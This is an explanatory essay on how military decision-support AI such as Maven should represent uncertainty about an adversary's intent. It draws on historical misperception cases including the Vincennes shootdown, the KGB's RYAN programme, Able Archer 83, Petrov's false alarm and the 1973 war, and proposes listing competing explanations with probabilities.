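# How military decision-support AI should represent uncertainty about an adversary's intent

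## Decision-support systems and the problem of judging intent

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Most of its judgements concern physical things, such as the position of a tank or the fuel left in an aircraft. Some concern intent, which is what an adversary's leaders or commanders mean to do, as distinct from what their forces can do. Nobody can see intent directly, and the signs of it usually allow more than one reading. A government that misreads them may start a war that neither side wanted, or fail to see one coming, so it matters how the software represents the chance that its reading is wrong.

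### From sensor data to a recommendation

Military decision-support software dates from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), early versions relied on handwritten decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. Wood and colleagues place the software's work within the "OODA loop", the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the observing and orienting stages, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. It then generates, compares and ranks courses of action for the person who decides.

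*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes in detail how Maven, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, follows these steps. The first step is collection. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its Maven system from 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Fusion then puts the results from all the sensors on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the programme, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Once a user has picked a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the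 user can order the strike from the same screen.

Assessment is the step between the map and the ranked options, where an analyst or a model works out what the picture means. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an invented example that shows how easily this step is overlooked. The software combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social-media posts about unusual military movement. It then ranks targets, listing for each a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. An analyst chooses a target and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already on station, and the only munition available has a larger blast radius. The officers must weigh the chance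 that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. "Preparing to move" is a judgement about intent, but the screen presents it in the same form as everything else. A person authorises the strike, but the software has already determined which options that person can choose from. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software of this kind.

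Warning and targeting systems may use the same sensors and map, but targeting software finds objects and proposes ways to strike them, while warning software looks for indicators of intent. Indicators are observable events, such as a unit leaving its garrison, that analysts take as evidence of what an adversary intends. Another sensor will often expose a targeting mistake because the mistake concerns something that exists now, whereas a warning concerns an event that has not happened yet. Errors in warning are either false alarms, when no attack is coming, or missed warnings, when one is. If commanders set the alarm to sound on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer attacks but get more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence or better use of it.

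In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the proposed uses of these systems into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and put early warning of preparations for war under prediction. They want extra scrutiny for any prediction that does not rest on well-understood physical laws. They also note that vendors' products tend to combine the categories, so a commander who buys a mapping tool may also get a forecasting tool.

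### Where the systems stand in late 2026

These systems are now in wartime use. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS credits Maven with helping to make that pace possible and estimates that the pace was ten times what the United States could manage before. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that Defense Department officials have said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, did not name any system in a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), but he said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds and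 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

These figures measure speed and do not include an error rate. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven had performed, though the first day's targets included a school at Minab. The US military has nevertheless kept adopting such systems. Combatant commands around the world had taken them up by July, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and in October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands.

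NATO's own version of the Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and the alliance's security board has accredited it for the classified network. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026), for the defence publisher Janes, gives the same date. The commander of the Joint Warfare Centre said that in an exercise this year the system automated the responses of the opposing forces, so it supplied an imaginary enemy's behaviour.

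Most public reporting on Maven concerns targets, but the platform also seems to be used to assess intent. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models help analysts interpret adversary intent. NATO's system will warn officials of worrying changes in Russia's posture as well as pick out targets, according to an article in The Times. That article is available here only second-hand, through Petrov (2026), *НАТО будет использовать Maven для отслеживания передвижения российских войск*, written for a Russian state broadcaster, so it deserves caution. Neither account includes figures on how often such readings of intent prove right.

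### Capability and intent

Analysts can judge an adversary's capability from physical evidence, by counting tanks, measuring runways and working out how far a missile will fly. If an armoured brigade drives up to a border, it is clear enough that it could cross. Judging whether anyone means to order it across is harder, for four reasons.

Intent cannot be observed, so it has to be inferred from indirect evidence. A brigade's movement can fit an invasion, an exercise, a bluff, or fear of being attacked. There is also little data to learn from. Developers can train an aircraft classifier on a great many labelled pictures, but no archive of comparable size records what leaders meant when they moved their forces. An April 2025 CSET report lists the indirect observability of human behaviour and the scarcity of data on war among the limits of decision-support systems.

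The adversary may also not have decided what to do. A government can send the brigade forward to keep an option open and decide later, perhaps after seeing how the other side responds. In that case there is no decision yet for intelligence to uncover. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to flipping a coin. After enough flips, an observer can be nearly certain that the chance of heads is 50% and still be unable to predict the next flip. More sensors would give a clearer picture of the brigade but would not reduce this part of the uncertainty.

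Crews can camouflage an aircraft, but states have stronger incentives to disguise their intent. A state planning an attack has reason to make its preparations look like an exercise, while one that is bluffing has reason to look as if it will attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that adversaries may feed a decision-support system spoofed sensor data. An adversary that learned which indicators the software weighs most heavily could stage or hide them.

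An adversary's intent can change in response to what one's own side does. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance of attack and a commander moves missile batteries forward as a precaution. The other side's warning staff will see the batteries and count them as a sign of a possible attack, so the estimate can itself change the adversary's intent. The estimate also becomes harder to check, because if no attack follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or the precaution may have deterred a real attack.

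Identifying an aircraft is a different kind of problem from judging intent. A dot on the radar is an airliner or a fighter whatever the operator believes, and flight records or a photograph can settle the question later. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, makes the point with enemy vehicles. Operators may doubt a machine's label in the moment, but they can in principle verify it and retrain a faulty model. The truth of an assessment of enemy intent cannot be known in advance and may stay in dispute afterwards. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not.

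The distinction between identifying an object and judging intent is sound but a little too simple. Calling an aircraft hostile, unlike calling it a fighter, makes a claim about what its pilot means to do. Some questions about intent can also be turned into questions about events. Analysts may never agree on whether a government means to invade, but by Saturday they can check whether a brigade crossed the border by Friday. Over many such questions, they can compare their stated probabilities with the results. Calibration is how closely the two match. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

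### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A system's assessment affects events only through the person who reads it, who may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when it is good (algorithm aversion). Experimenters have begun to look for both errors in military settings, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public.

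Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that automation bias grows when software combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and the operator has little time, because independent checking is the first thing operators drop. Pfaff cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who hold that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, since people stop watching a machine that seldom fails. Operators who see a system get vehicles right day after day may therefore place too much trust in its reading of an enemy commander.

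Both definitions depend on knowing how accurate the advice is. A trainer can tell whether an operator trusts a vehicle classifier too much if the classifier has a tested error rate. Estimates of intent seldom have one, so neither the operator nor the trainer can tell how much to trust them.

### Escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, the research organisation RAND adds that the increase must cross a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. The study separates three mechanisms by what the escalating side had in mind:

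- **Deliberate escalation:** a combatant raises the intensity or scope of the fighting on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a combatant acts on purpose without regarding the act as escalatory, and the enemy takes it as exactly that.
- **Accidental escalation:** somebody makes a mistake, as when crews bomb the wrong target or stray over a boundary.

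A 2023 policy brief from CSET describes how AI failures could lead to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. An offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, may cause unforeseen failures that lead to accidental escalation. A system that is insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong problem may give decision-makers bad information, leading them to escalate inadvertently. Deliberate escalation may follow when a state discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Its leaders can no longer be sure that critical forces will work or survive, and they may choose to escalate if war already looks imminent.

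Wrong estimates of intent mainly cause escalation through bad information, but they can also lead to deliberate escalation. Leaders who believe a false alarm and strike first have escalated deliberately by RAND's definition, because they meant to widen the conflict. Their error was a misperception, a mistaken belief about another state's intentions or capabilities, or about how it views one's own state.

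It is disputed how often such errors lead to war. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that wars rarely begin without leaders' authorisation and that leaders often hold back. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Iran's massive drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. This is good evidence against the idea that states simply stumble into war. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because a war that leaders order on a false belief is still authorised. Leaders also need a reason to hold back, and they are more likely to find one if the assessment in front of them includes other explanations and shows how thin the evidence is.

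CSET's brief recommends applying AI to narrow questions and leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to human judgement. If Batir's account is right, military use of AI already exceeds those limits. The division would be hard to maintain anyway, because software that selects and ranks the indicators influences human judgement before anyone begins to interpret them.

### The tasks in order

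A judgement of intent passes through six tasks before it reaches a decision, no matter who does the interpreting, and a mistake in an early task carries through to the later ones. The brigade at the border can serve as an example.

1. **List the explanations.** The brigade may be there to invade, train, threaten or defend. An explanation that nobody lists receives no probability at all.
2. **Estimate.** Analysts or software judge how probable each explanation is, given the indicators and how often such movements have led to attack before.
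3. **Word the estimate.** "Likely", "60%" and "60%, on poor evidence" may leave a commander with quite different impressions of the same analysis.
4. **Display it.** The screen can show the leading explanation alone or beside its rivals, and can put the recommendation before the evidence or after it.
5. **Train the users.** They need practice in relying on the estimate as far as its record justifies, and no further.
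6. **Decide.** The commander chooses between waiting, gathering more intelligence, taking precautions and striking, knowing that the other side will be watching the choice.

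## How warning signals have been misread in past crises

People misjudged intent long before they had software to help them. Working from radar screens, intercepted messages and agents' reports, they have mistaken an airliner for a fighter and an invasion for an exercise. Several of these cases are documented well enough to show where the judgement went wrong, one with records accurate to the second. Much of the later research on such errors builds on the work of the American political scientist Robert Jervis.

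### Jervis on misperception

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders misread other states in regular patterns. The most basic is that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. An analyst who expects an invasion sees a brigade at the border as the vanguard, while a colleague who expects none sees a training exercise, and both become more confident. Jervis thought this could be reasonable, because reports about other governments are too ambiguous to interpret without prior beliefs, and scientists also keep a good theory despite one odd result. Errors arise when people settle on a view early and then judge each contrary report separately, so that none seems strong enough to change their minds even though the reports together should. People also overlook that evidence that fits their own explanation may fit another equally well.

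Rivals tend to look more unified and deliberate than they are. A government's ministries, armed services and local commanders compete, improvise and make mistakes, but outsiders see only the results and read a plan into them. An article in Just Security attributes this to an evolved human tendency to assume intention where there is none.

States also underestimate how threatening they look to others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's book, breaks this error into steps. Leaders think their own conduct is milder than it is. When they admit it was harsh, they believe the other side forced them into it and assume the other side knows this. When the rival then reacts with hostility, they see it as unprovoked malice.

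### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The spiral model is one of two ways Jervis described in which misperception leads to war. One state threatens or punishes another, believing this will make it behave better, but the other becomes angry or frightened and readier to fight. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two governments with small differences can end up at war. In this model, the remedy is conciliation.

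In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions believing they will satisfy a rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and asks for more. When the state finally sets a limit, the rival does not take it seriously and crosses it. The remedy in this model is firmness. Notes on Jervis's article *War and Misperception* at adambrown.info link the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, when aggressors underestimated how willing other powers were to fight.

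The two models call for opposite responses to the same event. Suppose a brigade moves to a border just after the neighbouring country has held an exercise there. If the brigade's government is afraid, reinforcing the border will confirm its fear, and the neighbour should pull back or explain itself. If that government is testing how much it can get away with, pulling back will encourage it, and the neighbour should reinforce. The neighbour can't choose between these responses knowing only that the chance of attack is 40%. It also needs an assessment of why the adversary might attack.

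The MIT handout lists facts that would help a government choose between concessions and threats, though most of them are also questions about intent. The most important are whether the other state wants more than it has declared and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. A state that knows it is the aggressor will see a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely feels wronged may see a threat as proof that it is being wronged. It also matters how strong the other state is, whether its demands are legitimate, and whether a concession would give it the means to demand more.

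In *Three Types of Spirals*, the MIT political scientist Van Evera argues that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and that this stunted later research. He distinguishes three kinds, with different causes and solutions. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis complicated the deterrence model by pointing out that a threat can fail because the two sides disagree about what would count as harm, or about how likely anyone is to carry out the threat.

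### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) presents the evidence that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team took from the ship's data tapes and from the crew, whose accounts of what Aegis showed do not match the tapes.

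| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Veering off into an attack |

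The first error concerned the transponder, the device an aircraft uses to answer radar queries. An operator queried the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners share with the Iranian air force. He received a civilian code and, once, a military one. His equipment's range setting did not follow the aircraft, so it was still picking up replies from around the airfield, and the military code probably came from a military plane on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

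The crew then misread new evidence to fit the label. As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that it was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to match what they expect. The ship's air warfare officer repeated the reports to the captain, William Rogers, without looking at his own console, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the men who made them. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently. The several reports that Rogers heard may therefore have had one source.

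Much of the remaining evidence fit an airliner as well as it fit an F-14. The aircraft had taken off from a shared airfield, was heading towards the ship and did not answer the radio. It gave off no F-14 radar signal, but Rogers discounted this because F-14s can fly with their radar off. Crowe later argued that an attacker might well fly in a civilian airway. When an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement and carried on. The crew also saw separate events as parts of one plan. Iranian gunboats were fighting the ship, an Iranian patrol plane was in the air to the west, and a new aircraft was approaching. Rogers reasonably suspected a connection, but the new aircraft was an airliner running 27 minutes late.

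Senior officers disagreed about which mistake was decisive. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He thought even the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have kept its starting label of "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the crucial step was labeling an unknown aircraft hostile by default, before anyone had weighed any evidence. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the Aegis data alone. By contrast, when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the machine's classification was wrong.

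Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, offers a different explanation of the reported descent in *The Fog of War*. He writes that Aegis changed the airliner's original track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman, so that when the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the American jet. Fogarty's team thought it more likely that the petty officer had read out the range and his listeners had taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures himself. The team's timeline gives Cox's account some support. Two minutes before the launch, a crewman briefly called up the old number, which then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner.

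The crew took little account of how their own ship's conduct looked. According to Cox, Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while chasing the gunboats, and it sent seven of its ten warnings on a military frequency. Fogarty's team found that the pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the civilian distress channel either, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The crew still took his silence as evidence of hostility. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless, but Cox reports that he did not say so because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information.

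The Vincennes case is a false alarm, and most of its errors concern what the aircraft was. It bears on intent because once the crew had decided that the contact was an F-14, they took its purpose for granted instead of assessing it separately. The mistaken account also persisted after the event. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe's first public statement described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor.

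### RYAN, a search for one answer

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had years to interpret warning signals, while the crew of the Vincennes had minutes, but it still built its warning programme around a single explanation. In the early 1980s it set out to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear strike. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, found a speech in the Ukrainian KGB archives in which Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, spoke of a real risk of war.

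The Soviet warning program RYAN combined agents' reports with a computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, which calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984. The model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. But a ratio of power measures only capability. To infer that an American attack was coming, Soviet officials had to add their own belief that the United States would choose to start a war if it was strong enough to win, and the model could not test that belief, however many factors it included.

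The choice of indicators raised a similar problem. In August 1984 a KGB general named Shapkin explained the method to East German intelligence, whose foreign chief recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). The KGB had started with the most dangerous possibility, a surprise missile strike, and listed the signs of one. Shapkin worried that a long list would mislead his own staff, since NATO always kept about a third of its nuclear forces at high readiness. He wanted to keep only signs of preparations that an attacker would have to make.

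That would have shortened the list without improving it much. A surprise strike requires high readiness, but high readiness was also an everyday condition, so the KGB learned almost nothing from seeing it. A useful indicator seldom appears unless an attack is coming. Shapkin's method did not account for signs that would count against an attack. The KGB also sent its officers abroad with assignments based on the list, and people told to look for war preparations will usually find some.

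RYAN's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, reports that in the autumn of 1983 the project was still in the KGB's research wing, that the main decisions about it had not been made, and that Wolf called it a burdensome waste of time. The KGB's plans for the programme nevertheless grew, and by the summer of 1984 the agency had set aside 300 posts for it.

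### The Able Archer dispute

From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through every stage of alert. Jones and colleagues report that some aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In response, the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, stopped nearly all other flying for a week, and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in return, and the exercise ended quietly.

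Historians and officials still disagree about how close the 1983 crisis came to war. In 1984 American intelligence agencies wrote that they "strongly" believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) rejected that judgement after more than 75 interviews and a review of hundreds of documents. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had come to fear an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a "hair trigger".

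Miles argues from the other side's archives that this did not happen. An East German military overview showed advance knowledge of the exercise script. It treated the simulated nuclear escalation as part of the drill and drew no conclusion from it about what NATO expected. One Soviet general recalled that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed it would recognise a real order. Other officers told interviewers that nobody expected an attack. Miles also cites the 1984 estimate's point that a government which feared a nuclear strike would have alerted far more than a few air units.

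The documents from the time are Miles's best evidence. The officers' recollections count for less because they spoke years later and had reason to sound composed. The alert fits both accounts, since a careful staff might order one when facing a large exercise whether or not it was afraid. The evidence for a near-launch that week is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that some Soviet leaders feared a Western attack in those years. The National Security Archive (2025) published a Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 whose writer found the year's NATO exercises hard to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression. According to a CIA study it also published, nobody knew how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends.

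The board's criticism of the 1984 estimate is valid however great the danger really was. American analysts had at least three explanations for Soviet behaviour: propaganda against new US missiles, a struggle among Kremlin factions, or real fear. They knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions, yet they settled on one explanation and explained away evidence that did not fit. The board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought fear the least likely explanation, but it wanted the estimate to include the consequences of being wrong. Dismissing a real fear would have been far more dangerous than dismissing propaganda.

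American officials also struggled to see why their own side might frighten the Soviets. A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should reassure them, and wondered what they had that anyone would want. The spiral model also recommends reassurance, but Reagan could not see what the Soviets had to fear. Perroots later asked what would have happened if he had recommended a precautionary alert. The Soviet staff would have seen real forces preparing behind a simulated nuclear release, which was close to the attack they had been told to look for.

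### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Five weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received satellite reports of an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of rockets.

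The incident became public only in the 1990s, and the details come largely from Petrov, who later said that he had been far from certain. He explained his choice by saying that an American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, that the satellite system was new, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, he had a second source, the radars, that did not depend on the first.

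His main reason, though, was a prior belief about how an enemy would behave. Petrov fitted the new evidence to that belief, as Jervis describes, and he was right. Had the United States fired five missiles, by accident or as a limited strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning. The safer lesson is to compare a signal with what a real attack would look like, as Petrov did, rather than to assume that people should overrule machines. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore school of international studies, concludes from this episode, and from a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, that time to reassess can matter strategically.

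### October 1973, a missed warning

Israeli military intelligence had watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies mass on the front lines for days before they attacked on 6 October 1973. But it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. These assumptions became known as "the Concept".

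The Concept had rested on good sources, but it went out of date in late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war that did not require the weapons Egypt lacked. Israeli analysts continued to apply it and used it to dismiss evidence that should have tested it. They explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an annual exercise, which Egypt had announced, and the Syrian build-up as fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September 1973. They found it hard to explain why Soviet families began to leave both countries in a hurry, but did not change their conclusion. On 5 October they acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive but still judged the probability of war to be low, because they believed Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed.

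An earlier alarm made it easier for Israel to misread the warnings of war in October 1973. That spring, warnings of an Egyptian attack had led Israel to raise its readiness at considerable expense. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said that no war was coming, and his standing rose when none came. Israelis could not know whether the warnings had been false or Sadat had postponed the attack. American intelligence also thought war unlikely in October, but its analysts knew of the Israelis' judgement and respected it, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

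Early on 6 October a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin that day. That left too little time to mobilise the reserves before the attack. An Israeli commission of inquiry later blamed the analysts' persistent faith in the Concept, and Zeira lost his post.

Syria's build-up shows how hard the two models are to apply in practice. The Israeli analysts who thought Syria was moving troops out of fear had considered how Israel looked to Syria, as the spiral model recommends. They were wrong, because Syria was preparing to attack.

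### More recent crises

Recent cases are harder to judge because governments take decades to release the files that show who misread whom. An RSIS commentary discusses the exercises that China held around Taiwan in May 2024, days after President Lai Ching-te took office. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether they were there for political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. The commentary does not establish which reading was right or whether anyone acted on a wrong one, so the case illustrates the problem but is not a proven error. The commentary's best point is that leaders tend to take precautions before they can explain an event, because precautions require less confidence.

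McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, explains why people improve so little with experience at judging nuclear crises. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they forecast often and soon learn the result. People who judge nuclear crises have few cases to learn from, and they tend to write off each failure as exceptional. The historical cases are also a lopsided sample, because writers remember near-disasters and surprise attacks. Jervis warned that scholars know little about how accurately states perceive each other in peacetime. The cases can therefore show how judgements fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

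### What software could repeat or correct

A system that attaches one label to a contact or a troop movement would repeat the mistake made on the Vincennes and in Israel, and do so faster. Software can just as easily keep several explanations open and reassess each one when a new report arrives, which tired people do badly. But an Israeli system built in 1972 would probably have included the Concept as a rule and interpreted each new report according to it.

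Software has its clearest advantage in evaluating indicators. RYAN did not check how often a sign appears when no attack follows. A computer can do this by searching years of records for every earlier exercise, call-up and burst of radio traffic, but the records must cover uneventful months as well as crises. Otherwise, a larger database only makes the favoured answer look better supported, as RYAN's 40,000 factors did in Moscow.

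Systems that merge many feeds can also mistake one report for several. If an operator tags a contact as an F-14 and other programs then read the tag as data, a single misread transponder code will look like several independent confirmations. Developers can prevent this by storing the origin of every item and counting items with the same origin only once. On the Vincennes, the F-14 identification would then have rested on a single transponder reply, which the main Aegis radar record did not contain.

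The hardest gap to fill in warning data is the record of one's own side's actions. Warning systems rely on sensors aimed at the adversary, so they will detect a Soviet alert but miss the NATO exercise that prompted it unless someone adds the exercise schedule, friendly force movements and the messages sent. Commands often keep this information secret from the analysts who study the other side. In 1983, American officers saw the Soviet alert in East Germany and Poland but had no guidance on how the NATO exercise Able Archer might look to the Soviets.

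## Listing the possible explanations of an adversary's behaviour

The simplest way for software to report intent is a single score, such as "hostile intent: 70%". An operator can sort a hundred contacts by this score and set an alarm to sound above a threshold. But the score doesn't show which explanations make up the other 30%, and officers may disagree about what "hostile" means. A government that sends missiles to a border to extract a concession is hostile in one sense, even if it doesn't plan to fire them. Two analysts who agree completely about what is happening could score that movement at 80% and 10%.

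A list of possible explanations, each with its own probability, gives a commander more information than a single hostility score. Anyone who wants the score can add up the probabilities of the hostile explanations, but nobody can recover the list from the score. The list also helps a commander decide whether to be firm, as the deterrence model implies, or conciliatory, as the spiral model implies.

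### The usual explanations

Seven explanations cover most military movements whose purpose is unclear:

- Preparation to attack: leaders have decided to strike, or want to be ready if they do decide to.
- A coercive signal: leaders want the other side to see the movement and give way.
- A routine exercise: the forces are training, and will go home afterwards.
- A defensive move by a state that fears attack: leaders are protecting their forces or getting ready to resist.
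- An accident or local initiative: somebody misunderstood an order, or a commander acted without one.
- Deception: leaders want observers to draw a false conclusion, for instance by staging a build-up in one place to draw attention from another.
- None of these.

The last entry reserves some probability for explanations the analysts have missed. They will usually have missed some, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility, as the CIA veteran Richards Heuer pointed out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

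The headings need definitions that keep them from overlapping, because probabilities add up to 100% only if every case falls under exactly one heading. Egypt's build-up before the 1973 war, for example, could go under exercise, deception or preparation to attack. One workable rule is to sort cases by what the leaders mean to do next. Egypt's build-up then goes under preparation to attack, and deception is left for feints. Analysts also need a rule for leaders who have not made up their minds. Under the wording above, these cases go under preparation to attack if the leaders are deliberately keeping that option open.

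### State B's missile brigade

In a hypothetical case, State B has announced a missile exercise. Days before the exercise is due to start, one of State B's missile brigades leaves its garrison and goes radio-silent. A decision-support system in neighbouring State A detects both events, and its users have to judge what they mean.

Three explanations seem most likely. The brigade may be taking part in the exercise. It may be dispersing its launchers because State B fears an attack and doesn't want one strike to destroy them all. Or it may be preparing to attack. The other explanations seem less likely but stay on the list. For instance, a government sending a coercive signal usually wants it to be noticed, and radio silence makes that harder.

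Neither event helps to choose among the three explanations. Crews leave their garrison to train, to hide and to attack, and they have reason to stay off the radio each time, since they would use an exercise to practise the silence they need in war. State B's announcement of an exercise doesn't help either, because a government planning an attack could announce one as cover. State A's analysts need observations that are likely under one explanation and unlikely under another.

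| Observation | Exercise | Defensive dispersal | Preparation to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade leaves its garrison (seen) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Brigade goes radio-silent (seen) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Launchers drive to the announced exercise range | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
| Live warheads leave storage | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Ground troops move up, ready to follow a missile strike | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
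| State A raised its own alert shortly before | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |

Dispersal and attack are the hardest pair to distinguish. A state that is about to fire expects return fire, so it hides its launchers just as a state that fears attack does, and either may take warheads out of storage. Only the last two rows help with this pair, and neither is conclusive, because State B might plan a missile strike without ground troops, and the system will have a record of State A's own alert only if someone has entered it. If State B were planning an attack, it could also fake even the clearest sign of an exercise by sending a few launchers to the exercise range.

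### Observation and interpretation

"The brigade left its garrison" is an observation, while "the brigade is preparing to fire" is one possible explanation of it. If a system stores both as facts, it will count its own interpretation as evidence for an attack, which is circular. The crew of the USS Vincennes reasoned this way after labelling an Iranian airliner an F-14.

Even the plainer sentence contains some inference. The raw observation may be that a satellite image taken at dawn shows empty vehicle sheds. The term "radio-silent" adds more inference, because it implies that someone ordered the crews to stop transmitting. State A knows only that its receivers have picked up nothing, which could also happen if the crews had switched to landlines or a receiver were faulty. A careful system would store "no transmissions received since midnight" as the observation and "radio-silent" as an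 interpretation, with the name of whoever made it.

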